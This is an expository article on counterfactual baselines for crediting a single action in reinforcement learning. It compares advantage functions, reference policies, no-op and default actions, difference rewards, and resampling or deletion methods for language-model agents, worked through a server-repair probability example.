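# Counterfactual baselines for crediting a single action's contribution to a goal

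## What does it take to say that one action helped a goal?

An action's credit is how much it moved an outcome towards or away from a goal. This is easy to determine when a single action immediately produces the result, but harder when the result comes at the end of a long series of actions. When a chess player wins after forty moves, or a software agent repairs a server after a dozen commands, the only feedback is the win or the running server. Anyone who wants to learn from the success or explain it has to work out what each step contributed.

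Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards by trial and error, call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and considered giving each a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only in special cases, where the parts that earn the credit are largely independent.

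The difficulty grows with the length of the series. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical run of an agent built on a large language model at ten to more than a hundred turns, each consisting of a model output and the environment's response. Some common training methods give every turn in a run the same credit, so if the run fails, one wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct commands after it.

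Later authors have restated Minsky's question in much the same words. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six restatements and find agreement on the informal idea but not on the mathematics. Their survey lists nine different measures of an action's influence. One of their examples shows that an action can be optimal without contributing to the goal. An agent makes a series of choices, and the first alone decides whether it reaches the goal. After a correct first choice, every later choice is optimal because no alternative could do better, but none of them contributes anything.

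### One case observed, the other supplied

Judging whether an action contributed to a goal requires comparing two cases. Holland (1986) writes in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". In an experiment, the effect of a treatment on one person is that person's response under the treatment minus their response under another treatment, the control. Nobody can observe both responses, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score under that programme, but there is no score for the same child after spending that year on the standard programme.

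Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that a thing behaves the same way each time. A person who flicks a light switch assumes the room would have stayed dark otherwise, which is reasonable unless the light has been going on and off by itself. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case, for example by comparing pupils in the new programme with pupils in the standard one. Both depend on assumptions that are usually untestable.

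In software, an engineer can sometimes make a more direct comparison by saving the complete state of a machine just before a step, running the actual action, then restoring the saved state and running an alternative. Zhang shows that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased estimate of the credit, provided the restored state matches the original and both runs follow the same rules afterwards.

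A written log of what the agent did is a poor substitute, as Zhang shows with a small example. Suppose an agent picks tool A or tool B according to a hidden fact that is true half the time, and it always succeeds. In one possible world, tool A would have worked every time, while tool B works only when the agent picks it, so A is better by 0.5 on average. In another, the roles are swapped and A is worse by 0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no one can tell from the log alone whether picking A helped or harmed.

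### A service that must run again by a deadline

Estimation is therefore a separate problem. The meaning of credit is easier to see in an invented example whose probabilities are all fixed in advance, because nothing has to be estimated.

A computer service has failed and must be running again by a deadline. An agent has two steps to repair it. At step 1, the agent can wait, restart the service, restore it from a backup or reinstall it. At step 2, the agent can apply a patch or do nothing. The table gives the probability that the service is running again in time.

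| Step 1 | Step 2: patch | Step 2: nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Restart | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Restore from backup | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reinstall | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The agent restarted the service and then applied the patch, which gave it a 0.60 chance of success. The first two rows have a plausible explanation. A restart sometimes clears a fault on its own, and waiting seldom does. But a restart also takes time, and the patch works best when it has the whole interval before the deadline.

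### From expected outcomes to credit

The situation is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Here, that means the service is down and a certain amount of time remains. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires the description of a situation to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Zhang's two tools show what can happen when a record leaves some of this out. An action is one of the things the agent can do in the situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. It can be as simple as "always patch at step 2", which gives a single action probability 1.

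The outcome is a number that measures how fully the agent reached the goal. The same textbook chapter warns against including signs of progress in this number. In chess, the natural values are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing for captured pieces, because an agent that earned points for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In the repair example, success means that the service runs by the deadline. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected outcome (the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is the probability of success. The table's entries are therefore already expected outcomes, and in this example "outcome" will always mean that probability.

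The action value, written Q(a), is the expected outcome if the agent takes action a in the present situation and then behaves in a stated way, called the continuation. Q(restart) is 0.60 if the continuation is to patch and 0.40 if it is to do nothing, so restarting has no definite value until the continuation is specified.

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, object to using Q itself as the credit because an expected outcome includes everything that happens later, whether or not the action affects it. In their example, an agent moves along a line of positions. At each one it goes up, which earns 1 point, or down, which earns 0, and either way it arrives at the same next position. Suppose there are ten positions and the outcome is the total number of points. If the agent goes up at all nine later positions, Q(up) at the first is 10 and Q(down) is 9. If it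 goes down at all of them, the two values are 1 and 0. Each action value differs by 9 points between the two cases, although the first move has the same effect in both. The difference between Q(up) and Q(down) is 1 point in both cases, and that difference is what the move contributed.

With two actions there is only one difference to take. With more than two, as Pan and colleagues point out, it becomes ambiguous which other action should stand on the far side of the subtraction. The repair example has four first steps, and "not restarting" could mean waiting, restoring or reinstalling, which lead to very different chances of success. One can pick a single alternative or average over several. A general formula covers both:

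credit(a) = Q(a) − Σ w(b) · Q(b)

The sum runs over the actions b available in the situation. The weight w(b) is the probability that b replaces a, and the weights add up to 1. Both parts of the formula use the same situation and the same continuation. If all the weight is on one alternative, the formula is the difference between two action values. The mix may also include a itself, with any weight below 1. This moves the credit towards zero without changing its sign, because comparing a with itself adds nothing. When one policy supplies both the weights and the continuation, the result is the advantage, the usual measure in reinforcement learning. *DeltaTrace* (2026) states this identity in counterfactual terms.

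Credit is positive if the action raised the expected outcome relative to the alternative, and negative if it lowered it. Here, "baseline" means the full specification of what the actual action is compared with. Texts on reinforcement learning often use the word more narrowly, for the number that is subtracted.

### Four choices behind a single number

Whoever applies the formula has to settle four matters, and a bare statement such as "the restart helped" leaves all of them open.

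The most visible choice is the alternative, which is the action or mix of actions that replaces the actual one. Doing nothing is the most obvious alternative. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lists others, including a random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, and whatever the agent's own policy would typically have done. In the paper's definition, a credit score depends on the baseline policy as well as on the action and the course of events, so it can't be computed until someone specifies that policy.

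The continuation is easier to overlook because everyday speech usually leaves it unstated. Pignatelli and colleagues consider any measure of an action's influence incomplete without information about later actions, given as either a policy or a fixed sequence. Suppose the agent had restored the backup at step 1. If it then followed the fixed sequence from the actual run, it would still apply the patch at step 2. If it followed a policy, it might check the restored service first and decide that no patch was needed. An analyst comparing the restart with the restore therefore gets a different answer depending on which continuation is used.

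Crediting an action also requires deciding how to treat the plan's other steps, including earlier ones. For the patch, one has to decide whether to remove only the patch and keep the restart, or also to consider a version of the plan without the restart. The simplest choice is to leave everything else as it happened. This shows whether the last step was worth taking at that point, but it may not divide credit fairly when the plan's steps depend on one another. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages over many versions of the plan.

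The remaining choice is how to treat chance. The entries in the table average over luck, but in any one run the service either comes back or stays down. An analyst can compare the two averages, or ask whether the service would have come back in the observed run if the agent had waited, given the random events that did occur. Li and colleagues ask a question of the second kind, and keep the random events of the observed run wherever the compared case has the same situation and the same action.

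Zhang, whose definition of credit is close to the formula above, holds that changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. Zhang says the same of the horizon (how long one keeps watching) and the verifier (the test that decides whether the run succeeded). In the repair example, the deadline sets the horizon, and the test is whether the service is running. Two scores for the same action may therefore differ without either being wrong.

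The table already contains such a disagreement. Take waiting as the alternative to the restart, and let the agent apply the patch at step 2 in both cases. The credit of the restart is

0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10

so the restart lowered the chance of success. Now keep the same alternative, and let the agent do nothing at step 2 in both cases. The credit becomes

0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30

and the restart looks like a considerable help. The action is the same, and so are the situation, the alternative and the table of probabilities. Only the continuation has changed.

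The first score fits the agent's actual plan, since it went on to patch. Someone choosing at step 1 with no patch expected would need the second. In the line of ten positions, changing the later moves did not affect the credit, because they were worth the same whatever the agent did first and so cancelled out in the subtraction. Here they do not cancel out, because the patch adds 0.60 to the chance of success after waiting but only 0.20 after a restart. That difference of 0.40 is larger than the restart's lead without a patch.

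## What does the advantage function credit, and how does the reference policy change it?

The restart scored −0.10 against waiting when a patch followed, and +0.30 when nothing did. Both numbers are advantages, but they belong to different reference policies. One policy waits and then patches, while the other waits and then does nothing. In the usual notation, the advantage of action a in situation s is

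A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected outcome if the agent takes action a in situation s and the reference policy makes every later choice. V(s), the value of the situation, is the expected outcome if the reference policy makes the present choice too. It equals the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by the probability that the reference policy picks each one.

In this formula, the reference policy's probabilities at the present step determine the alternative, and its behaviour at every later step determines the continuation. The two policies above both wait at step 1 and differ only in the continuation.

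A different alternative can change the sign too. Let every policy patch at step 2, and suppose the reference policy restores the backup 80% of the time and restarts 20% of the time. Its value at step 1 is

V = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

so restarting has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24. A weaker reference policy, which restarts or reinstalls equally often, has a value of only 0.35, and against it the same restart scores +0.25. The best policy always restores, which gives it a value of 0.90 and the restart an advantage of −0.30. The table shows the advantages of all four first steps, with the patch to follow.

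| Reference policy at step 1 | Value | Wait | Restart | Restore | Reinstall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore 80%, restart 20% | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.24 | +0.06 | −0.74 |
| Restart 50%, reinstall 50% | 0.35 | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.55 | −0.25 |
| Always restore (best policy) | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.80 |

Restoring scores 0.30 higher than restarting in every row. Changing the alternative shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it can make a helpful action count as harmful, but it can't change which of two actions ranks higher. Changing the continuation can change the ranking, since waiting ranks above restarting if a patch follows (0.70 against 0.60) and far below it if nothing does (0.10 against 0.40).

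The advantage also has a reading in terms of sampling, which *DeltaTrace* sets out. Draw a replacement action from the reference policy without regard to the actual action, let the same policy finish both courses of events, and average the difference in outcome over many draws. Sometimes the draw produces the actual action again, and then the expected difference is zero. Separating out those draws gives

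A(a) = (1 − p) × (Q(a) − Q(others))

where p is the probability that the reference policy picks a, and Q(others) is the average value of the remaining actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each. For the restart against the first policy in the table, this is 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.24, as before. The more likely the reference policy was to do the same thing, the smaller the credit or blame.

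### The best policy as reference

*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) introduced the advantage, for the optimal policy only. Baird wanted to fix a weakness in Q-learning, which stores an estimate of Q for every situation and action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If an agent acts many times a second, one wrong action followed by optimal ones barely affects the final result, so the action values within a situation are almost equal, while values in different situations are far apart. A small error in the estimates can therefore reverse the order of two actions. In the limit of continuous time, Q contains no information about which action is best.

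Baird's remedy was to store the gap to the best action as a separate number, and to divide it by the length of a time step so that it would not vanish as the steps became shorter:

A*(s, a) = (Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, b)) / Δt

The star marks optimal behaviour from the next step on, the maximum runs over all available actions b, and Δt is the length of a step. On a simple control problem with noise or very short steps, Baird's method learned more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) defines the advantage for any policy and without the division, the form generally used today.

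An optimal advantage is never positive, because the best policy's value equals the value of the best available action. The best action scores zero and every worse action scores below zero, as in the last row of the table. These scores are useful for finding mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how much a good action achieves. Restoring the backup scores zero although it beats the next best first step by 0.20, and it would also score zero if all four first steps were equally good.

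A variant of the optimal advantage does produce positive scores. Developers often train a language model by rewarding success while penalising it for drifting away from the model they started with. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, prove that if this training reaches its optimum, the advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = β × log(π_trained(a) / π_start(a))

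where β is the strength of the penalty and the two π terms are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the action in situation s. An action scores above zero whenever training made it more likely. This is possible because the penalty stops the trained model from always choosing the best action, so the value in the subtraction lies below that action's value. The paper calls the starting model the reference policy, but later actions come from the trained model. The two jobs of a reference policy are therefore split: the starting model helps to set the alternative, and the trained model supplies the continuation.

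Oh and colleagues also tested the score with the wrong model in the denominator. They trained a small language model on two puzzle games, generated 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles, and used the score to select one attempt per puzzle. In Sokoban, where the effect of each move is certain, selecting with the true starting model in the denominator gave a successful attempt on every puzzle. Using an earlier version of that model did only 4.1 percentage points better than picking at random. A blend of the earlier version and the final model recovered about 60% of the gap. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, the choice of denominator hardly mattered, and every option stayed far below the best possible selection.

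For most public models, nobody outside the company has the true starting model. Oh and colleagues also concede that it is almost impossible to test their assumption that such models are close to optimal. The score may still help select good attempts in those cases, but it is not guaranteed to equal the advantage.

### The agent's own policy as reference

With a self-baseline, the reference policy is the agent's own. The advantages in any situation then average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, because V is defined as the average of Q with those same weights. An agent that restores 80% of the time and restarts 20% has an advantage of +0.06 for restoring and −0.24 for restarting, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.

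An agent that reliably restores the backup therefore gets little credit for doing so. Suppose an agent restores the backup with probability p and otherwise reinstalls, and always patches afterwards. The advantage of restoring is 0.80 × (1 − p), which is 0.40 if the agent restores half the time, 0.08 if it restores nine times in ten, and zero if it always restores. Restoring leads to the same 0.90 chance of success in all three cases.

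An action also has zero advantage when the agent has no alternative. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that first goes up or down, which earns nothing, and then has only one available action. That action earns 1 point if the agent went up and 0 if it went down. The forced action earns the point but has zero advantage, and all the credit goes to the earlier choice. This seems right, since the agent could not have done anything else at that step. Zero credit is harder to accept for the agent that always restores, because it had three worse options and avoided them every time.

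Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. Li and colleagues say the self-baseline isolates whether a particular action mattered compared with what the same policy typically does, while a fixed reference policy measures improvement over that reference. A programmer who wants to know which actions the agent should take more often needs the self-baseline, and an action the agent already takes every time can't become more frequent. To find out what the agent is worth, a manager needs a reference policy from outside the agent.

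Li and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate how much an outside reference can matter. An agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and the best route takes 13 steps. They used a form of the Shapley value to credit each step of the same route in two tests, changing only the policy that supplied the replacement actions. With random replacements, all 13 steps received similar credit, tapering off after the door. With a policy that walks the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and those steps in the first room that the walking policy would not have taken.

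### What would normally have happened

The self-baseline also has a causal interpretation. To settle which alternative to use when there are several, Pan and colleagues compare the action with what would have happened normally, an idea they take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. If "normally" means "under the agent's usual policy", the causal effect of an action on the expected outcome is

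E[outcome | s, a] − E[outcome | s] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the advantage.

In their line of positions, where going up earns 1 point and going down earns 0, the later points cancel out of the advantage. If the policy goes up at the present position with probability p, then

A(up) = 1 − p
A(down) = −p

An agent that goes up 90% of the time at this position earns +0.1 for going up and −0.9 for going down, whatever it does at later positions. Going up always earns 1 point more than going down, but the baseline that separates credit from blame depends on how often the agent goes up there.

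Pan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the advantage depends on later behaviour only until the present action stops affecting the expected value of what follows. A doorway is a typical case, since an agent that has to pass through it ends up in the same place whichever way it walked there. The condition rarely holds exactly, so they also tested a weaker claim, that the advantage changes less than Q with each update of an agent in training. This was true in a simplified version of the game Breakout. They expect this stability to fail where actions lead to entirely different branches, as waiting and restarting do in the repair example.

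The causal interpretation also requires that the agent can observe everything relevant about the situation, a limit Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If a hidden fact influences both the choice of action and the result, as in Zhang's example of the two tools, an average over past runs mixes the effect of the action with that of the hidden fact. Pignatelli and colleagues are even more cautious about a related measure, the counterfactual advantage, which they place close to causality but do not consider a satisfactory measure of causal influence.

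Li and colleagues object to the advantage on different grounds. In their test case, an agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether it earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the result is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The advantage correctly gives the last action on the luck branch no credit. But an agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both branches, so the choice of branch also has zero advantage, even when the agent chose skill and then made the right final move. Li and colleagues think choosing skill deserves more credit than choosing luck, and complain that the advantage doesn't account for what an action could have achieved with different choices at other steps.

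Li and colleagues' complaint is partly about the continuation, meaning how the agent acts after choosing a branch. For an agent that goes on acting at random, the choice of branch makes no difference on average. If the reference policy instead picks the branch at random but always makes the right final move, the skill branch is worth 1 and the luck branch 0.5. The average is 0.75, so choosing skill has an advantage of +0.25. A better continuation is enough to give the choice of branch the credit they want, but it does not meet their other demand, that credit should reflect the events of the particular run.

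### How the advantages of a plan add up

Advantages would be of limited use if the scores of separate steps had no relation to the success of the whole plan. Kakade and Langford proved that they do, in a result now known as the performance difference lemma. For a task with a fixed number of steps T, it reads

J(agent) − J(reference) = E[A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

J is a policy's expected outcome from the start of the task. All the advantages on the right use the reference policy for both the alternative and the continuation, while the expectation E averages over runs in which the agent acts. On average, the advantages along the agent's path add up to its total improvement over the reference policy. Kakade and Langford's version covers tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less, and includes an extra factor for that discount. *Note on Performance Difference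 Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise.

Sun derives the lemma by switching control from the reference policy to the agent one step at a time. If the agent takes the first step and the reference policy takes the rest, the expected outcome differs from that of using the reference policy throughout by the average advantage of the agent's first action, by definition. If the agent also takes the second step, the expected outcome changes by the average advantage of its second action in whatever situation the first one led to. After T such changes the agent takes every step, so the changes add up to the whole difference in expected outcome between the two policies.

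The algebra is equally short if the outcome arrives only at the end. The action value Q(s₁, a₁) is then the expected value of the next situation, V(s₂), and likewise at every later step. On average, the sum of the advantages is therefore

(V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₃) − V(s₂)) + … + (outcome − V(s_T))

Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the outcome minus V(s₁). On average, the outcome is J(agent) and V(s₁) is J(reference).

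In the repair example, the advantages of the agent's two actions add up to its total gain over the reference policy. The reference policy waits at step 1 and does nothing at step 2, which succeeds with probability 0.10. If the agent takes over for step 1 only, it restarts, and the reference policy then does nothing at step 2. The chance of success is now 0.40, so the restart's advantage is +0.30. If the agent takes over step 2 as well, the patch raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.60, so its advantage is +0.20. The two advantages sum to +0.50, which is the agent's 0.60 minus the reference policy's 0.10.

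The advantages add up to the correct total only if they are measured in situations the agent actually reaches. A patch is worth 0.60 after waiting, the situation the reference policy would have been in at step 2. Adding this to the restart's 0.30 would give 0.90, which is far too high. Kakade and Langford point out that this causes a problem in learning. A program that collects experience with an old policy learns about advantages in the situations that policy visits, but the gains of a better policy may lie in situations the old one rarely reaches. They recommend starting some runs from more varied situations and changing the policy only a little at each update.

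The reference policy also has to determine both the alternative action and the actions that follow. Suppose an analyst compares the restart with waiting but assumes that the agent's own patch follows in both cases. The restart then scores −0.10, and the patch, compared with doing nothing after the restart, still scores +0.20. These scores add up to +0.10, which is not the agent's improvement over waiting and then doing nothing.

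If the reference is the best policy, the lemma divides the agent's shortfall from that policy among the agent's actions. The restart has an advantage of −0.30, and the patch has an advantage of zero because the best policy would also have applied it. The restart therefore accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.30. With a self-baseline, both sides of the equation are zero because the agent is compared with itself.

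These sums concern averages, but the result of a single run also depends on luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses advantages to split a run's result into a part caused by the agent's actions and a part outside its control. In the repair example, if the service comes back in time, the outcome of 1 is the sum of 0.10 that the reference policy would have achieved on average, 0.50 from the agent's two actions and 0.40 from good luck. If the service stays down, the first two parts are unchanged and luck contributes −0.60.

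A training program has to estimate advantages from runs whose outcomes depend partly on luck. *CAPO* (2026) assigns one estimated advantage to each complete action of a language-model agent, and *AdaStep* (2026) warns that such step-level estimates can have the wrong sign. In one of its examples, an agent that had to cool an object also cleaned it. The cleaning received positive credit, although the success came from later actions.

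## What do doing nothing and acting at random measure as baselines?

Under a self-baseline, an agent that always restores the backup gets no credit for it, however well the restore works. An outside reference policy avoids this problem, but someone has to supply one, and a good one may take as much work to build as the agent itself. Doing nothing and acting at random are the obvious candidates because they take almost no work. Neither is as neutral as it looks, because there are several ways of doing nothing, with different results, and a random choice depends on how somebody has listed the options.

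### Several ways to do nothing

Some environments offer a no-op (short for "no operation"), an action with no effect of its own. In the repair example, the agent's no-op is to wait, and the service either recovers by itself or stays down.

Other environments don't let the agent do nothing. A chess player can't pass, and in some positions every legal move makes things worse. An analyst could still score each move there against an imaginary pass, but even the best one would count as harmful. Even where a no-op exists, its meaning may be unclear. For the driver of a moving car, doing nothing could mean letting go of the controls or holding the current course and speed.

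An analyst can also delete the step, so that the later steps directly follow the earlier ones. Deletion differs from a no-op if time matters, because only a no-op uses up a turn. Deletion may also make later steps impossible. If the plan is to open a cabinet and then take out a coat, deleting the first step leaves the agent reaching into a closed cabinet.

When agents work by writing to one another, doing nothing usually means sending an empty message. The other agents then continue with nothing to read from the sender.

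The most general approach is to specify a default action that replaces the actual one in the counterfactual. The default can be a no-op or some other action. If a company's instructions tell staff to restore the backup after every failure, restoring is a natural default because it would have happened without any special decision. The table gives the restart's credit under three defaults.

| Default at step 1 | Patch follows | Nothing follows |
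|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Restore from backup | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Reinstall | +0.50 | +0.40 |

### Difference rewards and the choice of default

Default actions have a long history in research on teams of learning agents. When many agents act at once and share one outcome, that outcome tells each of them very little about its own part. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described a remedy, now known as the difference reward. It compares the team's outcome with the outcome the team would have had if one agent had taken a default action and everyone else had acted as before:

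D(i) = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by its default)

G is the whole team's outcome. Suppose one agent handles step 1 of the repair and defaults to waiting, while another handles step 2 and defaults to doing nothing. If the first restarts the service and the second patches it, the first receives 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 and the second receives 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20.

The subtracted term uses agent i's default in place of its actual action, so the agent's choice at that step can't change the term. If the agent switches to an action that raises the team's outcome by 0.30, its difference reward also rises by 0.30. Each agent's difference reward therefore ranks its actions in the same order as the team's outcome does.

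This holds for any fixed default, so it doesn't help in choosing one. But the choice matters, because a restart followed by a patch counts as harmful under two of the defaults in the table and as very helpful under the third. In the 2017 paper that introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), Jakob Foerster and colleagues noted that it is often unclear how to choose the default action.

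COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions it could have taken, weighted by its own policy. This amounts to a self-baseline for one member of a team. It requires no default action, but once again, an agent that always makes the same good choice gets no credit for it.

### An empty message or a different message

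The difference between these two approaches is easiest to see in teams of language models. *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that solve mathematics problems by passing messages along a chain. In the simplest team, a Reasoner writes a plan, and an Actor reads the problem and the plan and gives the answer. To find out whether a particular plan helped, an experimenter can blank it and have the Actor answer from the problem alone, or have the Reasoner write other plans for the same problem and run the Actor on each.

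Let Q(m) be the expected outcome after message m, Q(empty) the expected outcome after an empty message, and V the average outcome over the messages the Reasoner would normally write. Then

Q(m) − Q(empty) = [Q(m) − V] + [V − Q(empty)]

The term Q(m) − V is the advantage of this message over the Reasoner's usual ones. The other term, V − Q(empty), doesn't depend on m, so it adds the same amount to the credit of every message the Reasoner might have written at that point. Comparing with an empty message therefore includes the value of having a Reasoner at all, while resampling measures only the first term.

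Suppose the Reasoner is equally likely to write any of four plans, which lead to success with probability 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the two middle plans have an advantage of zero. Measured against an empty message, each of these two plans scores +0.25 if the Actor would succeed with probability 0.25 on its own, and −0.10 if it would succeed with probability 0.60. The scores differ only because the Actor's ability to succeed without a plan has changed.

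Chen and colleagues treat the offset as a bias and prove that further sampling doesn't reduce it, because it is a difference between two true averages, not an estimation error. They also show that its size is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the gap between the best and worst expected outcomes that could follow from what the next agent reads. The second, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much blanking the message changes the distribution of what that agent reads. It equals 1 if the next agent sees the message word for word and the sender never normally sends a blank one. The offset may still be zero if the outcome doesn't depend on the message, and it is zero if nobody reads the message.

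Whether "bias" is the right word for the offset depends on the question. The offset is exactly what someone deciding whether to keep the Reasoner on the team needs to know, but it doesn't affect which messages the Reasoner should write more often.

A later version of the paper, *The Trace Is the State*, measured the offset on 150 problems from MATH500, a standard set of mathematics questions. The team had a third member, a Verifier that checked the Actor's work. For each problem, the Reasoner wrote four messages, and the rest of the team ran four times on each message. The paper compared the average result with runs in which the Reasoner's message was empty.

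On 52 of the 75 problems where the Reasoner's message had the most influence on the final answer, the four messages led to different success rates. The offset on these 52 averaged +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20, and the middle half of the values ran from −0.08 to +0.19. So on at least a quarter of them, the team appeared to do better with no message than with the Reasoner's average one. Some of that spread is probably noise, since each estimate rests on 16 runs with a message and a separate batch without one. On the other 23 problems, all four messages did equally well, and the offset was exactly zero on 22 of them. Nearly all of these were problems that the team always solved or never solved.

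The researchers also tried a fixed placeholder, which keeps the Reasoner visible in the conversation but contributes nothing. It made no detectable difference. Both versions test a team whose Reasoner contributes nothing, not a team built without one, because the Actor is still instructed to use the Reasoner's guidance.

Chen and colleagues use resampling for training. Their method, C3, freezes the conversation just before a message, has the agent write several alternatives and runs the rest of the team on each. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. They call the second average a leave-one-out baseline because it excludes the message being evaluated. It differs from leave-one-out credit, which replaces one step of a plan with a default.

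The estimates were fairly reliable. With four runs per message, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from 16 fresh runs (1 would mean the same order every time). Two separate sets of 16 runs agreed only slightly better, at 0.73. Using a trained model to predict the results, instead of running the alternatives, gave a correlation of 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit. None of the other training methods tested used an empty-message baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether resampling messages trains a better team than blanking them.

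Zhang's survey describes C3 as a method that replaces a turn with a declared default and usually has a language model estimate what would have followed, but in the C3 paper, the method samples its alternatives and runs them. The shared phrase "leave-one-out" may have caused the confusion. Zhang also warns that a different alternative or continuation changes the quantity being measured, and this does apply to methods that use a default. Zhang asks researchers to state their reference action and show that their conclusions hold under other plausible choices. A claim that the restart helped would fail this test, because the restart's credit when a patch follows ranges from −0.30 to +0.50 across the three defaults.

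### Deleting steps from a successful run

Deleting a step avoids the need to choose a default in its place, but one must still decide what to do with the steps that remain. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use deletion in *TrajEvolve* to find wasted steps in the successful runs of language-model agents. One of their test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and carries out tasks such as heating or cleaning an object.

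Their test goes through a successful run in order. At each step, it removes that step and any later steps that become impossible without it, which the paper calls dependent steps, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps count as redundant and stay out of all later replays. If the task fails, the step being tested counts as necessary.

Wen and colleagues give an example of why removing one step at a time is not enough. An agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom is pointless, and the walk back is needed only because of it. But if an analyst removes only the walk back, the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes, and the task fails, so the walk back looks essential. The test avoids this mistake because it checks the bathroom trip first. With that trip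 removed, the agent never leaves the cabinet and doesn't need to walk back.

The order of testing can also decide which step gets the credit. Suppose an agent switches on a setting, and later does so again to be safe. The test removes the earlier action first, and the task still succeeds, so the test marks that action as redundant. With the earlier action gone, removing the later one makes the task fail, so the test marks the later one as necessary, even though either action alone would have been enough. The Shapley value addresses this dependence on order by averaging each action's contribution over all orders.

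Deletion has particular trouble with steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, because the replay repeats the remaining actions exactly as they happened. If the agent looked in a drawer, saw a key and then took it, a replay without the look still takes the key, although the agent might not have known the key was there without looking. Wen and colleagues recognise that replay can't test these steps, and label all of them as necessary. In their two main environments, most actions change something and can be tested.

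Since the method tests only successful runs, it can't identify a step as harmful. Success counts as 1, so deleting a step can lower the outcome or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In the repair example, the restart reduced the chance of success by 0.10 compared with waiting, but in a run where the service came back, a deletion test could only classify it as necessary or redundant. Zhang describes a graded version called SPRO, which removes one step from a written solution and measures how far the probability of a correct answer falls. In principle, that probability could also rise, which would indicate that the step was harmful.

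The yes-or-no version seems to work for its intended purpose. Wen and colleagues used the labels to penalise redundant steps and to rewrite old runs without them. A small model trained this way succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for the strongest rival method, and its successful runs took an average of 7.9 steps instead of 8.8. Performance dropped further when they left out the rewritten runs than when they left out the credit for individual steps, so most of the gain didn't come from the credit scores.

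### Nothing from now on, or nothing from the start

All these forms of inaction also need a starting point. In the repair example, the comparisons with waiting start after the service has failed and assume the agent does nothing from then on. But suppose the agent caused the failure. The service was running normally and would have stayed up until the deadline with probability 0.95 if the agent had left it alone. The agent broke it, restarted it and applied the patch.

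Restarting still scores +0.30 against waiting with no patch to follow. The broken service is part of the situation in both cases, so its cause makes no difference. If the agent had done nothing from the start, however, there would have been no failure. Against that baseline, the break, the restart and the patch together score

0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35

The two results are consistent. If doing nothing is the reference policy throughout, breaking the service scores 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85, because a broken service left alone has a 0.10 chance of recovering in time. The restart and the patch add 0.30 and 0.20, as before, so the total is −0.35. Both the restart and the patch improved the situation at the time. The account is misleading only if it leaves out the break, as an incident report that begins with the outage might.

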